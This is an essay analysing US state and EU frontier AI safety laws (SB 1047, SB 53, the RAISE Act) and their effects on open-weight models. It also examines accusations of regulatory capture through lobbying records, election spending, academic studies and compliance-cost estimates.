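Wiener denied that any of this was licensing. In May, Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that he had personally rejected requiring developers to obtain a licence before release. The final text supports him, since the developer would have judged the risk itself and the state could have gone to court if it disagreed. A June draft came closer to licensing because, from 2028, it would have required developers to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before they used or released a covered model. By August, the annual audit had replaced this certificate.

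### The shutdown duty

Opponents used the term "kill switch" for the duty to be able to shut a model down. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM had launched the previous December, understood it as a duty to halt a model and every version derived from it. The group objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that developers have no control over a model once others have downloaded it. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, repeated the complaint in a letter that the committee's Democrats published in August.

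Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, told Lofgren that she had misread the bill and that the shutdown duty ended when the model left the developer's possession. He was right about the final text, which defined a full shutdown as stopping the training, the covered model "controlled by a developer", and all derivatives the developer controlled.

Earlier drafts gave people better grounds for worry. One tried to exclude openly licensed copies with a clause about licences "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis", which the California Chamber of Commerce called unnecessarily difficult to interpret. The next version applied the duty to derivatives only if they were under the developer's control, but set no such limit for the covered model itself. In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for the June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and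 Consumer Protection nevertheless told the open-source community that it could "rest easy".

Separately, operators of large computing clusters had to be able to cut off the resources a customer used to train or run models if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. This could have affected someone working with downloaded weights on a very large rented cluster, but not someone running them on a laptop or a few rented chips.

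### Who answers for a retrained copy?

Fine-tuning was a harder problem. SB 1047's duties to shut down models, secure derivatives and report incidents involving derivatives applied only to copies the developer controlled. Its duties to test derivatives for danger and to take reasonable care that they caused no critical harm had no such limit, and neither did its ban on release. A company that published weights therefore had to consider what strangers might do to them. It also had to take reasonable care, as far as was reasonably possible, that people could trace a derivative's actions back to that derivative, although no identifying mark yet reliably survives modification.

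Under the bill, responsibility passed to the fine-tuner only above a high threshold. An early draft set it at a quarter of the compute used for the original model. The June version changed this to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the final one added that the fine-tuning must cost more than $10 million. Below the threshold, the fine-tuner had no duties as a developer. This protected hobbyists and start-ups, but it left the original developer to worry about cheap modifications.

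The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range: "It is not clear that this is possible." It cited leaked figures indicating that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. According to OpenAI, 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, are enough to start changing a model's behaviour. That is about one 65-millionth of the original training data. The committee's remedy was to let a regulator adjust the compute threshold as evidence came in.

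The final definition of a derivative also appears to contain a drafting error. It covers copies fine-tuned within the compute limit only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excludes the cheap fine-tuning that was the main concern. Even under that reading, the original developer's tests would still have had to address the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

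### Why open developers thought they could not comply

On 8 August, three organisations that build or host open models, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, wrote to Wiener. In the letter, published by Mozilla (2024), they said that they shared the bill's goals but that developers would have to certify outcomes that were "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify". They argued that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will write a ransom note with it. They objected in particular to the draft's requirement of "reasonable assurance" that neither a model nor its derivatives would cause critical harm, and to the power of a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to decide later which models the law covered.

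A week later Wiener amended the bill. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, explains that "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" throughout. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors and a sister organisation of the group behind the 2023 extinction statement. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, and it depends on what a sensible person would have done rather than on the outcome. The amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division, though an existing agency took over some of its powers. They made the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning permanent, removed the penalty of perjury, and held developers responsible only for harm that their model had caused or "materially enabled". A developer was therefore not liable if a criminal could have done the same harm just as easily without the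 model.

*Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from the bill's sponsors to House Democrats, added that responsibility passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model. Wiener had pointed out in May that California's civil code already obliges everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others. People could therefore already sue the developer of a harmful model of any size, and he thought the bill made the standard clearer. These are good answers to the word-processor analogy, because no court would find a careful software company negligent when someone used its word processor to write a ransom note.

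They do not remove the difference between open and closed models. If tests show that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, a company that keeps the weights can rely on refusals and on its control over users' access, and a court may find that reasonable. A company that publishes the weights loses both safeguards, so it might have no lawful way to release the model openly. If tests find no such ability, both kinds of developer can release their models. SB 1047 therefore treated open and closed models alike unless a model was dangerous, in which case its developer could comply more easily by keeping it closed.

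Whether that was a defect depends on how often models would reach that point and how well tests could detect it. Wiener thought that no existing model had reached it and that the next generation probably would not either. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, opponents of an earlier draft conceded that it banned no existing open model but predicted "a gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, that draft counted dangerous abilities that emerged only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. This made it difficult for the developer of any strong open-weight model to rule out such abilities.

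The exemption for small developers didn't satisfy every critic either. Lofgren observed that start-ups have advanced models because bigger companies give them away, not because they can afford to train them. If Meta stopped publishing weights for fear of liability, companies with no duties under the bill would still lose a source of these models. Meta warned of harm to open models "relied on by startups and small businesses" in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024). In a second letter, the House Science Committee Democrats went further and said that the bill risked cementing the dominance of large AI companies, and that a regulator dealing with only a few major firms might come under their influence. This version of the 2023 accusation is more careful and doesn't assume bad faith. But it depends on the prediction that Meta would stop publishing weights, which nobody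 could test because the bill never became law.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting to its size threshold. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring where people used a system, which meant a large model would face strict standards even for basic functions. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe.

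Newsom never mentions open models in his message vetoing SB 1047, so it is weak evidence for either side of the argument about them. Some supporters of the bill doubted that the message gave his real reasons. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi noted that Newsom had warned of a "chilling effect" only weeks earlier, and found it implausible that he would have signed a broader bill. thezvi attributed the veto to industry lobbying, political ambition or worries about innovation. He also warned open-model advocates that rules for particular uses of AI, which Newsom seemed to prefer, might burden them more than SB 1047 would have. Taken at face value, Newsom's argument implied that a bill should also cover smaller developers, whom Wiener had deliberately exempted.

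### Transparency in California and New York

After the veto, Newsom consulted a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to match. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

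SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP but drops the $100 million test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law separates "frontier developers", who have trained such a model or begun to, from "large frontier developers", who also have annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A legislative analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), also lists protection for employees who report dangers. The law contains no shutdown duty, compulsory outside audit or ban on dangerous releases.

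Publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deploying it, so the developer must produce the same report as a closed competitor. A large developer's framework must explain how it protects its "unreleased" weights, but this requirement doesn't prevent the developer from releasing them. Someone who downloads and fine-tunes the model does not become a frontier developer unless their own training also passes 10^26 FLOP. The main constraint on a large developer is what it promises in its framework. If it promises not to publish weights above some level of danger, publishing them breaks the law, but the developer sets that level itself.

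The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 still resembled SB 1047, including a ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It also covered models made by distilling a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. That clause could have reached open-weight developers far too small to train a frontier model from scratch, but the Act's definition of a large developer limited its effect by requiring more than $100 million in total spending on training frontier models.

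Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced much of the text with language from California's law, including its definition of the models covered and its revenue test. They also removed the ban on deployment and the clause on distillation. As in California, the heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which must publish risk frameworks and follow them, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026).

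New York did add a regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Department of Financial Services can make further rules, so the duties may grow without a new vote. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Both state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

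| Instrument | Trigger | Main duty | Open weights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Report training plans, security and test results | No restriction; ordered an inquiry | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All such models; extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Documentation and copyright policy; above the threshold, also testing, risk reduction and security | Partial exemption for open-source models, lost if they pose systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
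| SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Safety protocol, tests, audits, shutdown ability; no release at unreasonable risk | Shutdown only for copies the developer controls; original developer answers for cheaply modified ones | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Publish a risk framework and release reports; report incidents | Same duties as closed models; release allowed | In force since January 2026 |
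| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with a state office that can make rules | Same duties as closed models; release allowed | Takes effect January 2027 |

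## What have AI companies lobbied for, and does it show bad faith?

If a company warned of catastrophe to win a regulatory moat, it should lobby for strict rules, especially ones that open-weight developers and small rivals would struggle to meet. Most large AI companies have instead asked lawmakers to narrow, delay or drop rules, including some that would have spared their smaller competitors. Anthropic, the main exception, has backed several measures that would bind it, though it worked to weaken one of them first.

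Bad faith here could mean either that a company doesn't believe in the dangers it describes or that it doesn't want the regulation it asks for. Lobbying records are much better evidence of what companies want than of what they believe.

### OpenAI in Brussels

After his Senate testimony in May 2023, Altman toured world capitals and called for global AI regulation. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, compared these public calls with documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The documents concerned the draft AI Act's "high-risk" category, which carried duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials that they worried about the Act treating general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In a seven-page white paper sent that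 September, the company argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

OpenAI asked lawmakers to scrap an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work, and to rely on labelling instead. It asked for exemptions for minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. It also wanted providers to be able to update a system for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment.

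OpenAI got much of what it asked for. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave foundation models a shorter list of duties, and OpenAI told TIME that it had supported making them a separate category. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that it had commented at the request of policymakers and supported the EU's goals.

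The documents show that OpenAI wanted lighter duties than its chief executive's speeches suggested, but they don't fit the moat theory well. Keeping general-purpose models out of the high-risk category helped all their developers, including those who release open weights. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to risky tasks, which are often smaller than the companies that build the models. If this was an attempt to shift compliance costs, it shifted them to the model builders' customers rather than their competitors.

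The white paper also contradicts Altman's testimony less directly than it seems to. OpenAI wrote it eight months before he asked the Senate for licences, and the paper dealt with uses such as hiring and exams, not with models that might copy themselves or help make weapons. A person could consistently want few rules for GPT-3 and strict ones for a far more capable successor. Altman made that reading harder to accept in May 2023, when he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the warning.

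### The letters on SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was a fairer test. It addressed catastrophic risks that the companies had themselves described, applied only to very expensive models, and would have been easier for a closed developer to comply with than for an open one. A closed company that wanted a regulatory moat had good reason to support it.

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. In a letter to Senator Wiener in August 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government and that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised what the bill did. Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill. Google, the other leading closed developer at the time,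 also opposed the bill.

Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill, as their earlier accusations would suggest. Meta warned that it would discourage open releases, and Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer argued that its thresholds were arbitrary and would burden start-ups. The companies accused of seeking a moat were therefore lobbying against the same bill as some of their accusers. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported it.

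In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill only if the legislature amended it. It objected to letting the state punish developers before any harm had occurred, and proposed judging a developer's safety plan after a catastrophe instead. It also wanted to remove the new state agency that would have overseen frontier models. Wiener accepted some of these changes in the August amendments, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

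A company seeking a moat would be unlikely to start by asking for weaker enforcement and no regulator. Mozilla and other open developers objected to the same agency. Still, the companies' opposition to SB 1047 does not prove that they never wanted protection from competitors. Under Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant firm gains only if the price it can charge rises by more than its own costs. OpenAI may have judged that the bill failed that test, or hoped for federal rules it could influence more. The letters do rule out the simpler claim that the leading laboratories wrote SB 1047 to suppress open models and then pushed it through.

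### Lighter laws and the Massachusetts bills

The companies accepted transparency laws more readily. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, both companies expressed support while calling for federal legislation.

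Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and other frontier developers already followed, and that without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety. A sincere company could make this argument because it wanted a minimum standard to stop careless rivals from undercutting it. A calculating company could make it too, because a law that copies its existing practices would cost it almost nothing while adding to its rivals' costs. Those rivals are other frontier developers, however, since SB 53 places most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

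Anthropic and OpenAI backed different versions of a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts. The version Anthropic supported required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports on the results, and let the attorney general sue companies and seek civil penalties. In July 2026, some weeks after Anthropic's endorsement, OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

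The twice-yearly outside testing Anthropic asked the state to require would have cost Anthropic money too, which is evidence that it sincerely wanted regulation. This is weaker evidence against the moat theory than it may appear, because a rich company can afford the testing more easily than a poorer one. OpenAI's choice is harder to explain with that theory, since OpenAI was also rich and sold closed models but didn't support the stricter bill when it had the chance.

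### Election money

Political donations show what company leaders and investors will pay for, which sometimes differs from what a company says in a letter. Most of the money in the 2026 elections went through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures from the tracker Tech Influence Watch reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

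Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a larger total of more than $180 million, which AI developers and a few rich individuals, including Altman, Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated to industry-affiliated groups by late September. The total includes donations to groups that do not disclose their donors and is not limited to spending on congressional races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) give details about who paid.

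| Group | Main donors | Aim | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Brockman and his wife, Anna | Light regulation, and one national set of rules that overrides state laws | About $100 million at its launch in August 2025; just over $20 million left after the election | Stan |
| Public First | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic has given millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that it does not spend them on elections | Stronger safeguards | About $15 million on one New York primary | Sledge; Stan |
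| Meta's committees | Meta | Candidates friendly to AI | $65 million from Meta, of which they refunded $25 million | Anastasakos |

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent its $15 million supporting him. Sledge, using federal election records, puts the combined figure slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act.

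Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act. The law applied only to the largest developers, so the group was not protecting start-ups from having to comply with it. Its donors may have feared a patchwork of state laws, or that a large company would stop releasing models on which start-ups relied. But Sledge notes that they also include investors in OpenAI, who would benefit directly if the law spared the biggest companies. OpenAI's position looks inconsistent too, because the company welcomed the RAISE Act in December while its president, Greg Brockman, was funding Leading the Future. Brockman's donations are not company policy, but if OpenAI's leaders had wanted state regulation as a moat, his donations worked against that goal.

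Leading the Future's money is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that the group routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

Neither network bought much influence in the general election. According to Sledge, only 5% of their combined direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either side lost their races. Brockman reportedly cancelled a further $25 million donation, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) also found that the groups opposed to regulation struggled to turn spending into victories, in an election marked by anger over data centres.

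Technology money had more success in California, the state with the most AI companies to regulate. Wolffe (2026), in *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election*, counted at least $50 million from technology companies and investors in races for the legislature. The money helped elect nine business-backed Democrats. Shortly before the vote, Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, found that at least a fifth of all contributions to outside groups in those races came from technology interests. The donors included Uber and a cryptocurrency billionaire, and some were concerned with data centres, so not all of the spending was about AI safety laws. But the industry told Johnson and Kimelman that it wanted to protect innovation from overregulation.

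### What companies sell and what they support

How a company makes money is a fairly good guide to its view of open weights. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so every good free model creates customers for it. Meta earns its money from advertising, and Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut the company because selling access to models was not its business. A year later, as Meta pursued what he called superintelligence, he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. Anthropic and OpenAI make most of their money by selling access to closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* says that if open models turn AI into a commodity, the two companies' profit margins could shrink just as they prepare to go public.

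AI companies do not always take the position their revenue would predict. When dozens of companies signed a letter supporting open-weight AI in July 2026, Google and OpenAI joined them, but Anthropic did not, although all three sell mostly closed models. A general letter of support commits its signatories to little, and OpenAI could sign it without giving away its best models. Still, if revenue predicted a company's position, all three should have been on the same side.

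The best evidence for the accusation comes from the same summer, when Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both warning federal policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Amodei argued that nobody can recall weights once they are published. OpenAI focused on distillation, which Trump administration officials accused Chinese companies of using to copy American models. Advocates of open models replied that treating distillation as theft could lead the government to restrict independently developed models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said that losing access to the Chinese models would be a big problem for researchers.

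Both companies had an obvious commercial interest in these warnings, which concerned a product that competes directly with what they sell. OpenAI denied that progress in Chinese open-weight models was an argument against openness and called for a national framework, but it had not explained how open models would fit into one. Because of this vagueness, critics can suspect the worst but cannot point to a text in which OpenAI asked for a ban.

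A correlation in 2026 between AI companies' business models and their opinions about publishing models does not show which came first. A founder who thinks powerful models are too dangerous to publish will start a company that keeps them closed, and will then have a commercial reason to hold that opinion. An engineer who thinks secrecy is the greater danger will more likely build or join an open company. Business models can also change beliefs over time.

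### What researchers have found about capture

Two academic studies have looked at the industry's influence more systematically, and both found more pressure for weak rules than for strict ones.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, in January and February 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The paper defines capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, a company can capture policy by preventing a law as well as by obtaining one.

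A majority of the interviewees worried that the industry would get weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening or would work. One thought regulatory barriers to entry made no sense "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", since the cost of training already keeps newcomers out. Another said that moats were not yet a goal because developers had not managed to commercialise their products. That reason has expired. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

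One former congressional staffer described something close to a moat, saying that large companies might want to write their existing practices into law, which would save them new compliance spending and force competitors to operate at the same level. Wei and colleagues also noted that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. But most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. They named 14 goals for regulation, which makes it hard to say when a policy goes against the public interest.

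Seventeen interviews can show which kinds of influence informed people worry about, but not how common each kind is, especially as the researchers showed interviewees a list of mechanisms before asking which ones mattered. The interviews also took place before the fights over SB 1047 and SB 53. Wei and colleagues doubted the good faith of some accusations of capture because they came from companies and investors whose interests they served, and cited Andreessen and LeCun among their examples.

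In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, from lobbying and political donations to "ethics washing", and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

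The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and 49 articles contained a narrative that justified them. The most common narrative was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). None of the 11 recurring narratives was a call for stricter rules to prevent catastrophe. If large companies had mainly been using fear to obtain regulation, some sign of it should have appeared in reports on the Bletchley summit, which was about those fears.

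The study's authors acknowledge that it does not measure how much capture occurs or show that any mechanism changed a law. It also defines capture very broadly. Nearly a third of all instances involved companies disregarding or misinterpreting existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, rather than shaping new ones. Because the coders recorded narratives that they thought rationalised capture, they may have passed over a company's call for safety rules as ordinary policy advice. Neither study can show what any executive believes.

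### From interest to insincerity

A closed developer profits if people fear open models, so its executives would warn of danger even if they didn't believe in it. The usual argument from motive is that they therefore don't believe in it, but this doesn't follow, because executives who did believe in the danger would give the same warning.

A profit motive makes an executive's warning about AI less informative. Suppose an observer starts by thinking it equally likely that an executive does or doesn't believe AI could be catastrophic. Suppose also that a believer would warn the public 80% of the time, and that a disbeliever with nothing to gain would do so 10% of the time. After hearing a warning, the observer should put the chance of sincere belief at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If the disbeliever stands to profit and would warn 60% of the time, the chance falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%.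 These numbers are invented, but with any similar ones, a motive can make a warning nearly useless as evidence of belief without making it evidence of disbelief.

Statements and decisions made when the speaker had less to gain are better evidence. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In February 2019, when Amodei led research at OpenAI, the company initially withheld the full weights of GPT-2, citing possible misuse. This was over a year before it sold access to any model. The fear is also much older than these companies. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

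OpenAI's early correspondence is less flattering, though it suggests that the safety argument for secrecy came before the company had a product. In a January 2016 email that OpenAI later published, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the company came closer to building powerful AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime, partly because it helped with recruitment, so the company's self-interest favoured openness at that stage.

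Academics who share the fear, such as Hinton and Bengio, have no models to sell, so restricting open-weight models would not bring them customers. They might have other interests, such as research funding or public attention. Still, their belief in the danger is harder to explain if companies invented the danger than under the more modest theory that companies found an existing fear useful.

That modest theory does not require anyone to lie, and it is the hardest to dismiss. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, says that regulatory capture "need not be a corrupt" process. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains one way it can happen. Lawmakers know they lack expertise, so they turn to experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies. An honest engineer at a closed laboratory may recommend the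 safeguards she knows, such as monitoring users and suspending accounts, without considering that nobody can apply them to downloaded weights. The resulting law could harm open developers without anyone intending it.

Motives also don't settle whether the danger exists. Companies that sell fire alarms profit from the fear of fire, which is a real danger. An executive can exaggerate a risk that later turns out to be real, and a sincere scientist can be wrong. Anyone deciding what to do about open-weight models needs evidence about what the models can do and what difference open release makes, even if they know every executive's motives.

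### Amodei, Baker and Sacks

In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called this "complete and utter nonsense". David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, repeated his charge that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily meet. Kahn reports that Sacks later pointed out that Amodei had not addressed the alleged remark himself. The remark remains hearsay, and a prediction that one's company will dominate would not prove a plan to achieve this through regulation.

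Amodei answered with a long post on X. He thought that Silicon Valley libertarians saw all regulation as capture, while many other people saw it as a check on corporate power. He considered both views too simple because a rule's effect depends on its contents. He wrote that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that would slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage, citing exemptions for companies below a certain revenue or training cost and rules that applied only to the most capable models. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing, and argued that open models only partly solve this, since they need computing too. He wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" and address their particular risks.

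The laws Anthropic has supported match what Amodei said about small companies. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both exempt them from the heaviest duties. But those exemptions don't help a large company that publishes frontier weights, and such a company may be a more serious competitor to Anthropic than any start-up. Amodei promised to leave room for open models but didn't say how much, or what a developer would have to prove before releasing one.

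Sacks replied that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. He argued that models would have to wait for testing and approval while China imposed no such delay. He said that Amodei considered frontier AI too powerful to spread widely, while Sacks and his allies considered it "too powerful to centralize". Kahn thought this was a false choice. He wrote that large restaurant chains probably cope with food safety rules more easily than family businesses do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules.

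The restaurant comparison is imperfect because opening a restaurant does not cost hundreds of millions of dollars and a chef cannot give away unlimited copies of a meal. Sacks's objection about approval queues applies to licensing, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes a developer wait for permission to release a model. His complaint about centralisation is more substantial, and it would stand even if Amodei were sincere. If frontier models are too dangerous to publish, a few companies will control them, and somebody has to decide whether that is less risky than publishing them.

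## Do safety rules cost small developers more?

Much of the cost of complying with an AI safety rule is fixed, as it is with food safety rules for restaurants. Developers of large models usually have more revenue to cover it.

### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law requires every developer to buy a $5 million outside audit before it releases a model. One company plans to spend $1 billion on training and another plans to spend $20 million, and each expects revenue 20% above its training cost. The audit adds 0.5% to the large company's costs and 25% to the small company's. The large company's expected profit falls from $200 million to $195 million. The small company's expected profit of $4 million becomes a loss of $1 million, so it doesn't train the model.

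If the law instead exempts training runs that cost $100 million or less, the small company keeps its $4 million and the large one still pays for its audit, so the rule slightly handicaps the large company. Anyone who calls such a rule a moat therefore has to show both that compliance is expensive and that the exemption doesn't cover companies that would otherwise compete.

### What compliance would cost

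The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, estimated the cost of compliance for developers of general-purpose models in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It based the estimate on the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would assign five extra people to internal tests for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries. It added €101,000 to €410,000 for outside evaluation and a flat €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures a company uses to check its own work.

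| Training compute (FLOP) | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 2.15 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The largest model requires 33 times as much investment as the smallest, but its compliance cost is less than twice as high. Compliance therefore takes a share of the smallest model's budget that is 19 times as large. The critics are right that small developers bear the heavier burden, but a cost of 1.34% of the budget would rarely decide whether a company builds a model.

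The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and some of its assumptions make compliance look like a small share of a developer's investment. It counts the full price of buying chips, which a developer could rent or reuse. It also assumes every developer spends €41 million a year on staff, a figure based on OpenAI's spending. If a leaner company spent €5 million on staff, its total investment in a 10^24 FLOP model would be about €24 million, and the same compliance bill would be a little over 3% of that.

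American estimates are mostly in hours. The Commerce Department expected its reporting rule under Biden's executive order to take at most 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. Rinehart (2025) reports in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that trade groups considered this far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company guessed that the rule would cost each developer $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

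Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several chatbots to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate the hours needed to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. These estimates are weak evidence, and the chatbots read an early version of the bill that required regular outside audits. But even if lawyers did all the work at $100.61 an hour, a wage from one of California's official cost estimates, the highest first-year estimate comes to about $283,000. The bill applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on training.

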